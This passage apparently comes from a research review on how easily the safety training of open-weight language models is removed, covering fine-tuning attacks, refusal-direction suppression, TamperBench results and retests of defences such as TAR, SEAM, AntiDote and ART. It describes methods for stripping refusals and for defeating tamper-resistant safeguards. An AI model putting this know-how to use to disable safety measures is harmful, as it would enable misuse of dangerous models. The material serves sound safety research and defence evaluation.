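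Redundancy protects the refusals only while the safety delta is in place. A user who leaves out a fail-closed adapter, or subtracts it after a merge, gets back the original Llama-3-8B, on which suppressing one direction raised attack success to more than 90%. NeuronGuard can be removed the same way because Gao and colleagues also trained it through LoRA, but leaving out their adapter would also remove the developer's task training.

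The original versions of the models in these experiments are already public. The methods can make tampering harder only if a model's developer applies them before the first release and does not publish the unhardened version.

### Further fine-tuning

None of these groups tested whether its hardened models keep refusing after an attacker trains them further. Coalson and Hong tested jailbreaks, suppressed directions and pruned neurons. Xie and colleagues tested several kinds of pruning and the suppression of one direction. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary tasks, but the defender did that training, with the safety method running alongside it. Ying and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker does not retrain the model.

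The results therefore apply to jailbreaks and training-free tampering, and the resistance may not carry over to fine-tuning. Someone who prunes neurons or suppresses directions has to find enough of the parts that refusals depend on, and redundancy makes that harder. Fine-tuning on harmful answers doesn't require finding them, because training adjusts every weight that makes those answers less likely. It could weaken ten refusal directions at once, or leave them in place and strengthen other activity that overrides them. Redundant refusals might still take more examples or training steps to overcome, but none of these experiments measured how many.

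## Experiments that remove safety by fine-tuning

Each step of fine-tuning on harmful answers changes every weight that makes a refusal more likely, in proportion to its influence on refusal. Fine-tuning can make the model comply without reversing what safety training did, because a network with billions of weights has many nearby settings at which it complies, and reaching any one of them is enough.

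Suppose a model has two weights, u = 1 and v = 2, and refuses whenever its refusal score, 3u + v, is above 0. The score starts at 5. Training changes u three times as fast as v because u has three times the influence on the score, which reaches 0 at u = −0.5 and v = 1.5. If a defender freezes u, training can still lower v, and the score reaches 0 at v = −3. The model complies in both cases, but with u frozen it takes ten times as many steps at the same learning rate.

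Researchers have known since 2023 that removing a model's safety training takes little fine-tuning. That year Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed refusals by training on a handful of harmful examples and found that harmless data could also weaken refusals. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish then used LoRA to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200.

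### Freezing the layers that matter

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether a defender can stop fine-tuning from removing safety by freezing the right part of the network. They fine-tuned six open-weight models on up to 100 harmful examples each. To locate the damage, they copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, while it answered. Copying at shallow layers had little effect, but copying from a certain depth onwards restored the refusals. The layers above that depth could evidently still produce a refusal from undamaged activations, so the layers below it seemed to be the ones to protect.

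Lee and colleagues therefore froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training with 100 examples. Llama-3.1-8B, with 18 of its 32 layers frozen, refused 92–96% of harmful requests before the training and at most 1% after it. The other five models refused at most 4% after it. In the Llama model, copied activations now restored refusals at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15, so the training had broken refusals in a later part of the network than before. Wei and colleagues had also frozen weights, which failed to protect refusals in much the same way.

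Freezing did make safety harder to remove, as it does in the two-weight example. The frozen Llama model still refused after ten harmful examples, but not after 25. When five of 100 training examples were harmful, it still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, but when 15 were harmful, it refused only 8–14%. Freezing could therefore help a company that fine-tunes customers' models when the customers' data might contain a few harmful examples. It doesn't protect open-weight models, because the person who downloads a model decides which layers to train.

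The near-zero refusal rates make the frozen models look slightly less safe than they were. A separate classifier rated 23–92% of their answers unsafe, compared with 84–98% when nothing was frozen. The share of answers that were safe despite containing no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning.

Fine-tuning also left the models able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, though this no longer led them to refuse. A linear classifier trained on the original models' activations still separated the two kinds of request in the fine-tuned models, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.995. Base models without safety training separated them almost as well, so this ability probably comes from pre-training.

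Lee and colleagues also tried a repair that removes the two strongest directions of the harmful weight change. After short training runs, it brought refusals back to 76–100% of requests in four models. Under two ordinary variations in the training, the repaired Llama-3.1-8B recovered 74% and 35% of its original refusal rate instead of 99%. An attacker who knew about the repair reduced the recovery to zero.

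### Why harmless training data can have the same effect

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a mathematical explanation for why training on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics or customer service, can weaken refusals. They assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in the space of all weights, and that training for an unrelated task starts out at right angles to them. Safety would survive if training continued in a straight line, but the direction of each step depends on the current weights, so the path can curve toward the sensitive directions.

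In simplified form, suppose the path accelerates towards a sensitive direction at a constant rate γ. After training time t it has moved ½γt² along that direction. The damage grows with the square of this distance, multiplied by the sensitivity λ:

loss of safety ≈ ½λ(½γt²)² = ⅛λγ²t⁴

Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, doubling the training time early in training multiplies the damage to safety by at least 16. Such rapid growth would explain why refusals can seem stable and then collapse. One of these conditions is that the path the weights take during training bends towards the directions in which safety is sensitive to change. The proof therefore shows how harmless data can damage safety, but not that every harmless dataset will.

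A rival explanation is that the damage comes from a small number of harmless examples whose training signal conflicts with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by training separately on the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a random selection. All three damaged safety about equally, so screening out the most conflicting examples would not have protected the model. The paper also reports that safety training makes a model less sensitive to small weight changes, whereas Springer and colleagues assume sharp sensitivity. Both could be right, since a model can be less sensitive overall and still very sensitive in a few directions.

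### TamperBench

Most fine-tuning experiments use their own models, training data and tests, so their results are hard to compare. TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues published in February 2026, applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Two kinds fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one changes its activations while it runs.

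For each combination of model and tampering, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations. Among those that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than 10% of its original value, they reported the one with the highest harmfulness score. This score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when answers are compliant, specific and convincing. The exam sample had 560 questions, so a model that scores 45% has a standard error of about two points, and the limit allows it to lose only 4.5 points. The limit therefore reliably excludes only badly damaged models.

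Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Among models with seven or eight billion parameters and no special defence, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Versions of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques, produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful answers was almost as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 through LoRA, so an attacker gains little from the more specialised method. Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two harmless kinds averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious kinds.

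Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions, which have learned to hold a conversation and usually to refuse harmful requests. After malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base model 0.84, and other sizes of Qwen3 showed a similar pattern. But post-trained Llama 3 models usually scored higher than their base models, though the difference was clearest at one billion parameters and very small at three and eight billion.

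Part of this contrast arises because the harmfulness score combines how willing a model is to answer with how good its answers are. After tampering, Llama's base and post-trained models refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones wrote better answers. The post-trained Qwen models refused more often than the base ones and also wrote worse harmful answers. So the Llama result is not evidence that post-training made refusals easier to remove, and surviving refusals explain only part of the Qwen advantage.

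In a smaller test, LoRA training on 64 harmful examples brought two larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B, to 0.93 and 0.86 respectively. Both scored higher than the 8B models in their families, so size alone gave no protection.

### How the defences ranked

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist various attacks. Only two did noticeably better than the original. TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's exam accuracy from 45% to about 18%. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers that didn't follow the required format. CRL, which disrupts the internal processing of harmful requests, lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious tampering.

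ReFAT, one of the methods that suppress a refusal direction during training, was also among the five and gave no clear protection. This is the closest available test of whether training a model to refuse without its usual direction also helps against fine-tuning. The question remains open for fail-closed training, which disables up to ten directions together.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the original papers' recommended settings. TAR again did best, but it lowered the average malicious score only from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, the score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both post-trained models. CTRL and T-Vaccine left the models least useful, cutting exam accuracy on the Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the average malicious score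 stayed at 0.70 or above.

Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, and a defence that works against a limited attack can be useless against a stronger one. A tuned version of Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against an attack limited to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. But every version that Hossain and colleagues tuned still scored at least 0.82 against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning.

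### Dangerous capability grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues estimated how much dangerous knowledge a stripped model has, which a harmfulness score does not measure. They multiplied each model's compliance with dangerous requests by its accuracy on related questions. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples.

Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but hardly changed accuracy, which was about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. Multiplying these accuracies by 95% compliance gives 0.52 and 0.81. These products understate the difference between the two models, because accuracy corrected for guessing is about 40% for the smallest and 80% for the largest.

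With safeguards in place, the product stayed below 0.05 for most models, whatever their size, except Llama-3.3-70B, which complied more often from the start. A publisher who tests only the safeguarded version would therefore see almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest. The gap also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. This means that refusals hide more knowledge in larger models, not that they are easier to remove.

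Multiple-choice tests can miss some of the damage that fine-tuning does. When Dombrowski and colleagues asked open-ended trivia questions, the fine-tuned models' answers typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original models'. The loss was smaller in larger models. Suppressing the refusal direction instead of fine-tuning left answer quality almost unchanged.

### What removal costs in capability

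*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared these two ways of removing refusals on six models, three of them reasoning models. Fine-tuning used 5,000 examples for each model, 100 of them harmful. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused and the average relative loss over seven tests of general ability.

| Model | Refused, as released | Refused, fine-tuned | Refused, direction suppressed | Ability lost, fine-tuned | Ability lost, direction suppressed |
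|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Fine-tuning removed more refusals than suppression on three of the six models and fewer on the other three, but it reduced general ability by 13.4% on average, compared with only 2.2% for suppression. Much of the loss from fine-tuning was in following instructions, where Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 79.9% to 30.9%. When the models summarised long conversations, fine-tuning raised the share of summaries with factual errors by an average of 41 percentage points, whereas suppression lowered it slightly.

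The damage from fine-tuning also made three of the six models less helpful with cyberattack requests, even though they refused less, whereas suppression made all six more helpful.

Fine-tuning can remove safety with smaller losses than these. Halloran used the same training recipe for every model, and most of the examples were harmless text that may have eroded other skills. Four of the six fine-tuned models lost more than 10% of their MMLU score, a loss that Hossain and colleagues would have rejected on their own exam. They tried 40 configurations for each model and found ones that combined high harmfulness with a smaller loss. Fine-tuning also worked on the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, where suppression largely failed. An attacker with the resources to try both methods can choose whichever works better on a given model.

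### Does safety added through LoRA take less training to remove?

No published study seems to have trained the same refusals into the same model with both a LoRA patch and full safety training, then measured how much fine-tuning each version withstands. The closest comparisons, by Mou and colleagues and Coalson and Hong, tested jailbreaks and general ability instead. There is therefore no basis yet for claiming that either version is easier to train away, although one might expect the patch to be, because it can change each weight matrix in no more directions than its rank allows, while full safety training has no such limit.

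*Vaccine* (2024) trained safety into Llama-2-7B through LoRA, merged the adapter, and then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples for an ordinary classification task. When 200 of those examples were harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of harmful requests, compared with 79.2% for a version without safety training, so some of the LoRA safety survived. However, it was weak to begin with, since 48.6% of answers were unsafe even when the later training data contained nothing harmful. The experiments did not include a version with full safety training, so they cannot show whether using LoRA made any difference.

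Some evidence suggests that low-rank safety is not necessarily fragile. *LoX* (2025) amplified the safety delta of a safety-trained Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning the model further. In all three tests, amplifying only the delta's strongest directions protected refusals best. Amplifying the whole delta made the model produce meaningless text sooner. But amplification made the strongest directions larger than ordinary training had, so their durability may come from their size rather than their low rank.

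Once an adapter is merged, later training acts on the combined weights, regardless of how the safety delta was produced. Any difference in durability between safety trained with LoRA and safety trained with full fine-tuning would have to come from the weights themselves, for example from how sensitive refusals are to small changes in them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a reason to test whether the two methods are equivalent instead of assuming it. It cites evidence that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds prominent new directions to weight matrices. In its own experiments on Qwen2.5, one kind of training data caused broad misbehaviour through LoRA and almost none through full fine-tuning.

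The fine-tuning method also matters. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on clean data erases backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, better than LoRA does. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular material. In models that had unlearned the material by updating all their weights, LoRA brought it back in fewer steps than full fine-tuning did. A step of one method may change a model more than a step of the other, though, so this is not a pure comparison of efficiency. Removing refusals partly resembles both tasks, because it erases one behaviour and brings back another. In TamperBench, which tuned the settings for each method separately, LoRA and full fine-tuning were almost equally effective at removing refusals.

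An experiment to settle the question would start with a model that follows instructions but has no refusals of its own. Researchers would use the same examples to train several versions to refuse, some with LoRA at different ranks and one by updating all the weights, and then merge the LoRA adapters. The versions would need similar refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests before the test. Otherwise a version that refused nearly everything, as Mou and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Llama often did, might seem durable only because it started further from compliance.

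The researchers would then fine-tune each version on increasing numbers of harmful examples, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning and tuning the settings for each combination. They would record the smallest number of examples and training steps that made the model comply while keeping at least 90% of its general ability. Suppose, hypothetically, that one version failed after 20 examples and the other after 40, whichever removal method was used. If this held across several models and repeated runs, the second version would be more durable. If the order changed with the removal method, neither would be more durable in general. The answer would matter mainly to developers who keep the unpatched weights private.

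## Independent tests of tamper-resistant training

Developers can try to make safeguards survive fine-tuning by including attacks in the safety training. Developers' own tests have often shown strong protection, but TamperBench, which let the attacker choose among many configurations, found little benefit from most defences. Retests by other groups help to explain this difference. Several examined TAR, which trains a model to stay safe after a simulated attack, or SEAM, which trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages it.

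### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has a safeguard. In each round of training they simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful material for 64 steps, and measure how unsafe the result is. They then adjust the original weights so that the next attacked version will be safer. In simplified form, training looks for the weights θ that minimise:

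λ₁ × average[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

L_safety is high when the attacked model is unsafe, and it is averaged over several kinds of attack. L_keep is high when the unattacked model does badly on ordinary text or processes it differently than before. The two λ values set the balance between the two losses.

Suppose one version of a model complies with 1% of harmful requests before an attack and 90% after it, while another complies with 3% before and 30% after. The first version scores better under ordinary refusal training, which measures only the unattacked model, but the second scores better under TAR, which takes compliance after an attack into account.

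Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the model after 64 steps of the attack would take too much computation. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the correction calculated for the attacked model directly to the original.

The choice of L_safety also affects how long the resistance lasts. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high error on harmful text, the model learned to raise the attacker's error for the first few steps, and then the attack recovered. Rewarding high uncertainty about the next token in the attacked model hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

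They used this version to suppress dangerous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, a set of four-choice questions used as a proxy for such knowledge, and on MMLU questions about other subjects. The post-attack figures are averages over 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of which ran for 500 steps.

| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
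| No defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Best earlier method, after attack | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| Other subjects, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other subjects, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

TAR kept accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge near the level of guessing, but accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 points on average. The averages after attack also make the defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker needs only one method that works. Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance varied, particularly against attacks unlike those used in training.

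A second version of TAR, which protects refusals, was much less effective. After five kinds of fine-tuning, attack success averaged 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

TAR is designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a method intended to leave a successful attacker with a useless model.

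Their method, SEAM, relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers, g_harm, points away from the gradient for ordinary answers, g_ord. The full objective has three terms:

L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_harm, g_ord)

L_unlearn makes harmful answers less probable, so an attacker has to train the model further to restore them. L_refuse trains the model to refuse. The last term is lowest when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

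Take a model with two weights, and let g_ord = (1, 0) and g_harm = (−0.8, 0.6). Both gradients have length 1, and their cosine is −0.8. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to lower the harmful loss changes the weights by −η × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.8η, −0.6η). Multiplying this change by each gradient gives the effect on each loss:

change in harmful loss = (−0.8)(0.8η) + (0.6)(−0.6η) = −η

change in ordinary loss = (1)(0.8η) + (0)(−0.6η) = +0.8η

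The model gets better at harmful answers and loses ordinary ability almost as fast. But in the example, a step in the direction (0, −1) would lower the harmful loss by 0.6η and leave the ordinary loss unchanged. Only exactly opposed gradients would rule out such a direction. The gradients also change as the weights move, so SEAM's designers had to test whether the damage builds up over a long attack.

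The tests used 1,000 harmful examples to attack Llama-2-7B at five strengths and repeated each attack 20 times. Harmfulness is a classifier's average rating on a scale from 0 to 100, and ability is average accuracy on four general benchmarks.

| Attack | Harmfulness, no defence | Ability, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
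| Second | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| Third | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| Strongest | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

The SEAM model mostly kept refusing under weak attacks, but produced strings of disconnected words under the two strongest. Without the cosine term, attacks left general ability almost intact, so the term does cause this collapse. It also roughly triples training time, because its gradient depends on how the two gradients it compares change with the weights. SEAM estimates that change by comparing each gradient at nearby settings of the weights.

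SEAM barely degrades the model for ordinary users. Before any attack, its average ability score was 50.8%, compared with 51.6% for the original model, and it refused 16% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 24%.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 while ability stays above 30%. By that standard, SEAM withstood every attack in their main comparison. But when they trained SEAM on half of the harm categories and attacked it with the others, the weakest attack narrowly succeeded, with harmfulness at 11.7 and ability at 49.7%. They also report that SEAM withstood some attacks meant to preserve ordinary ability, but they leave attacks designed with the trap in mind to future work.

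### AntiDote: a trained adversary

TAR's simulated attacks are slow because each one is a short training run. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) replaces those runs with a second, adversarial neural network, which takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt as input and directly outputs a LoRA update meant to make the model comply. In alternating steps, the adversary learns to produce more damaging updates and the model learns to prefer safe answers while an update is in place. A separate loss, calculated without the update, preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

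Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on data that was 20% harmful. With AntiDote, 5.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a set of harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 38.1% with ordinary safety training and 28.5% with TAR. Accuracy on the attacker's ordinary task was slightly higher with AntiDote than without it.

This attack was fairly mild. Booster also did well against it, with 8.8% unsafe answers, but gave almost no protection against full-strength fine-tuning in TamperBench. A low rate here is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. AntiDote also stores its defence in a rank-16 LoRA adapter on top of public models. Like the other hardened adapters, it can protect a model only if the original weights stay private.

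### Repeating the original tests

The first detailed retest of these methods appeared in December 2024. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

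Qi and colleagues ran each attack on RepNoise five times with its developers' published model, code, data and settings, changing only the random order of the training examples. Under two of the settings, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as a model with no defence. The original result was reproducible, but the results varied widely between runs. They found the same problem when they repeated three of the TAR developers' attacks.

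Random variation favours the attacker, who can run an attack several times and keep the best result. If a single run has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five runs will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A defender who reports one run, or an average of several, can therefore describe a safeguard as durable even though most attackers who try a few times would defeat it.

Other small changes had similar effects, including using different software for the same training run and slightly reformatting the test questions. Qi and colleagues mostly used kinds of attack that each defence's developers had said it could withstand.

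Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later retested TAR in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counting the training steps needed to bring Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 60% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Under the gentlest of five training settings, the TAR model was still at 31% when they stopped after 510 steps. Under the other four, it reached 60% in 66 to 126 steps, while a model with no defence needed 10 to 30.

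Part of that gap arises because the undefended model started at 48% accuracy and the TAR model at 29%. A fairer comparison is with a model that an ordinary unlearning method had reduced to 20% accuracy. That model needed 20 to 33 steps under the same four settings, so TAR took roughly two and a half to four times as long. This is a real gain, but far short of the resistance to hundreds of steps that TAR's developers reported. RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to develop, needed only 30 to 40 steps.

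### Tampering that avoids training altogether

TAR and SEAM both defend against fine-tuning. But a pre-trained model may already be able to answer a harmful request, in which case an attacker only has to stop it from refusing. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested attacks of this kind in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026). They suppressed the refusal direction in the defended models (a change widely known as abliteration), dictated the opening words of the answer, and combined the two.

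The table shows attack success on harmful questions from BeaverTails, a standard test set, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Defence | No attack | Opening words dictated | Direction suppressed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM failed because its trap works only when an attacker moves the weights along the harmful gradient, and suppressing a direction does not use gradients. The model therefore didn't self-destruct. When Kuo and colleagues applied one fixed version of the suppression, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 61.5%.

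TAR resisted tampering much better, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4% before any attack. Its resistance also varied between model families. On a small Gemma model, suppression raised attack success from 5% to 76%.

Kuo and colleagues trained both defences themselves instead of using the developers' models. They trained SEAM on different data from the original, and their simulated attacks for TAR lasted 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, so the original recipes might have done better. They also tested only the version of TAR that protects refusals. The other version suppresses knowledge, which disabling a refusal direction might not restore.

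Their results for fine-tuning cast further doubt on SEAM. After training on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, the undefended model answered 76.6% of harmful requests, the SEAM model 73.4% and the TAR model 50.4%. Wang and colleagues had measured a harmfulness of only 9.5 for SEAM after training on data that was 20% harmful, but they used an older model and a different measure. The two studies also used different data to train SEAM, which may explain part of the gap.

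*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reached a similar conclusion with other models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model called SafeLM that had safety built into its pre-training, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Two kinds of tampering that required no training substantially increased harmful answers. One gave the model hostile instructions and dictated the opening words of its answer, and the other suppressed refusals inside the model. The paper recommends that publishers separately test resistance to tampering through prompts, internal activations and weights before releasing a model.

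### What a best-of-96 score measures

The figures of 73% and 26% come from a generous scoring rule. Kuo and colleagues prepared 96 versions of the suppression, which differed in where and how strongly they acted. They put every harmful request to all 96 altered models and counted it as answered if any model gave a harmful answer, but they gave the unattacked model only one try at each request.

This rule can make many weak attacks look like one strong attack. In an extreme case, 96 versions could each answer a different one of 100 requests, and the combined score would be 96% even though each version succeeded only 1% of the time.

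Mistakes by the automated judge add up in the same way. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, a request with 96 safe answers would have a 62% chance (1 − 0.99⁹⁶) of counting as a success. The actual effect would be smaller because a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar answers, so its mistakes are not independent.

Kuo and colleagues also measured attacks with fewer versions. Their results on BeaverTails separate the two defences clearly:

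| Versions of the suppression | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 4% | 5% |
| One, chosen on other requests | 58% | 6% |
| Ten, chosen on other requests | 70% | 15% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

A single well-chosen version of the attack defeats SEAM on most requests, so the scoring rule hardly matters there. Against TAR, a single version succeeds on 6% of requests, barely above the 5% without any attack. The rate rises to 26% only with many attempts at each request.

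The higher figure has some relevance because an attacker with the weights can make many attempts. But someone seeking dangerous instructions would also have to recognise which of 96 answers was correct, and a person without expertise may be unable to do that. The BeaverTails results are the most reliable in the paper, because the paper gives conflicting figures for the full search against TAR on two other test sets, including both 33% and 77% for HarmBench.

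The rule also makes it harder to compare model sizes. Suppression succeeded on 38% of requests to the smallest SEAM model and 73% of requests to the largest, but the largest model has more layers, so the attacker had 96 versions to try instead of 48.

### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), a remedy that works like TAR but takes less compute. During training, they suppress the refusal direction in the current model and calculate how to make harmful answers less probable in the altered version. They apply that correction to the unaltered model, which they also train to refuse.

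The next table shows how often attacks that suppressed the refusal direction in Gemma-3-1B succeeded on BeaverTails, and how often the unattacked model refused ordinary harmless requests.

| Defence | Attack success | With ART | Harmless requests refused | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 93% | 49% | 0% | 11% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |

The paper summarises the gains as 10 to 20 percentage points. That range fits fairly well when ART is added to SEAM or TAR, but ART alone gained 44 points here and 34 on Llama-3.1-8B. Using ART alone also affected ordinary users most, as a model that had refused no harmless requests began to refuse one in nine. These were everyday instructions, not the suspicious-looking ones that usually provoke over-refusal.

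ART alone did not reduce attack success after fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, which was 76.8% with ART and 76.6% without. The best combination was ART with TAR, where attack success was 43.0% after fine-tuning and 67.0% after suppression. An attacker who chose suppression would therefore still succeed on about two-thirds of requests.

ART may leave so much unprotected because it suppresses only one direction at a time. Coalson and Hong found that a model trained this way could still fail when they suppressed all its training directions at once. Kuo and colleagues also deliberately kept their training short, so a longer version might do better.

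### Following a model through the whole attack

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then fails looks the same in such a test as one that fails after 50. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead measure models every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. At each point they multiply safety by capability, and then average the products over the run:

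score = average over the run of [safety(t) × capability(t)]

Safety is the error rate on WMDP biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another. If a model were perfectly safe but incapable for half the run, and perfectly capable but unsafe for the other half, its score would be 0. Averaging safety and capability separately and then multiplying would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

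TAR ranked last of eleven models, with a score of 0.145. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no added defence, scored 0.316. A version of Llama 3 with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, but each test had only 100 questions, so its 0.005 lead over the undefended model is too small to mean much.

TAR scored low because its capability averaged only 14.4% over the attack. Its average error on the biology questions was 91.7%, well above the 75% expected from guessing. The model was probably failing to give valid answers, as TAR models sometimes did in TamperBench, so the high safety figure is poor evidence that the dangerous knowledge was out of reach.

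The score is a flawed measure of resistance. The top model was Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, and a model that already knew little biology would score well without resisting anything. SEAM would also lose points for working as intended, since a model that collapses under harmful training loses its capability. A publisher would consider that collapse a success if the model works normally until someone attacks it. The separate curves of safety and capability over time are therefore more informative than their combined average.

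### A theoretical limit on slowing fine-tuning

Better versions of these defences might still make fine-tuning very slow. Rosati and colleagues analysed the limits of that approach. They begin with curvature, which is how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Where curvature is high, training steps must be small, or they overshoot and break the model.

Raising the curvature of a loss in one direction can slow learning in another. In the loss ½(Lx² + y²), with weights x and y, L is the curvature along x. If the step size is more than 2/L, x grows with every step instead of shrinking. At a safe step size of 1/L, each step multiplies y by 1 − 1/L, so halving y takes 7 steps when L = 10 and about 6,900 when L = 10,000.

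Their own defence, SpecDef, uses this effect. It multiplies some singular values in a few weight matrices by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the change, so the model gives the same answers as before. Scores on general tests changed by at most one point. With singular values multiplied by 10,000, every attempt to retrain dangerous biological knowledge into an unlearned Llama model with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, broke the model instead. With another algorithm, Muon, a multiplier of 100,000 was needed to break the model in every run. Smaller increases can speed up an attack. At a multiplier of 1,000, one harmful fine-tuning attack finished in about 33 steps instead of 293, although it broke the model in at least one of three runs.

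However, Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands such a defence can undo it. Under standard assumptions about the network, only changes to the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the network's n matrices. For any whole number k, an attacker can reduce M to its k-th root by adding at most (k − 1)n layers:

M → M^(1/k), at a cost of (k − 1)n extra layers

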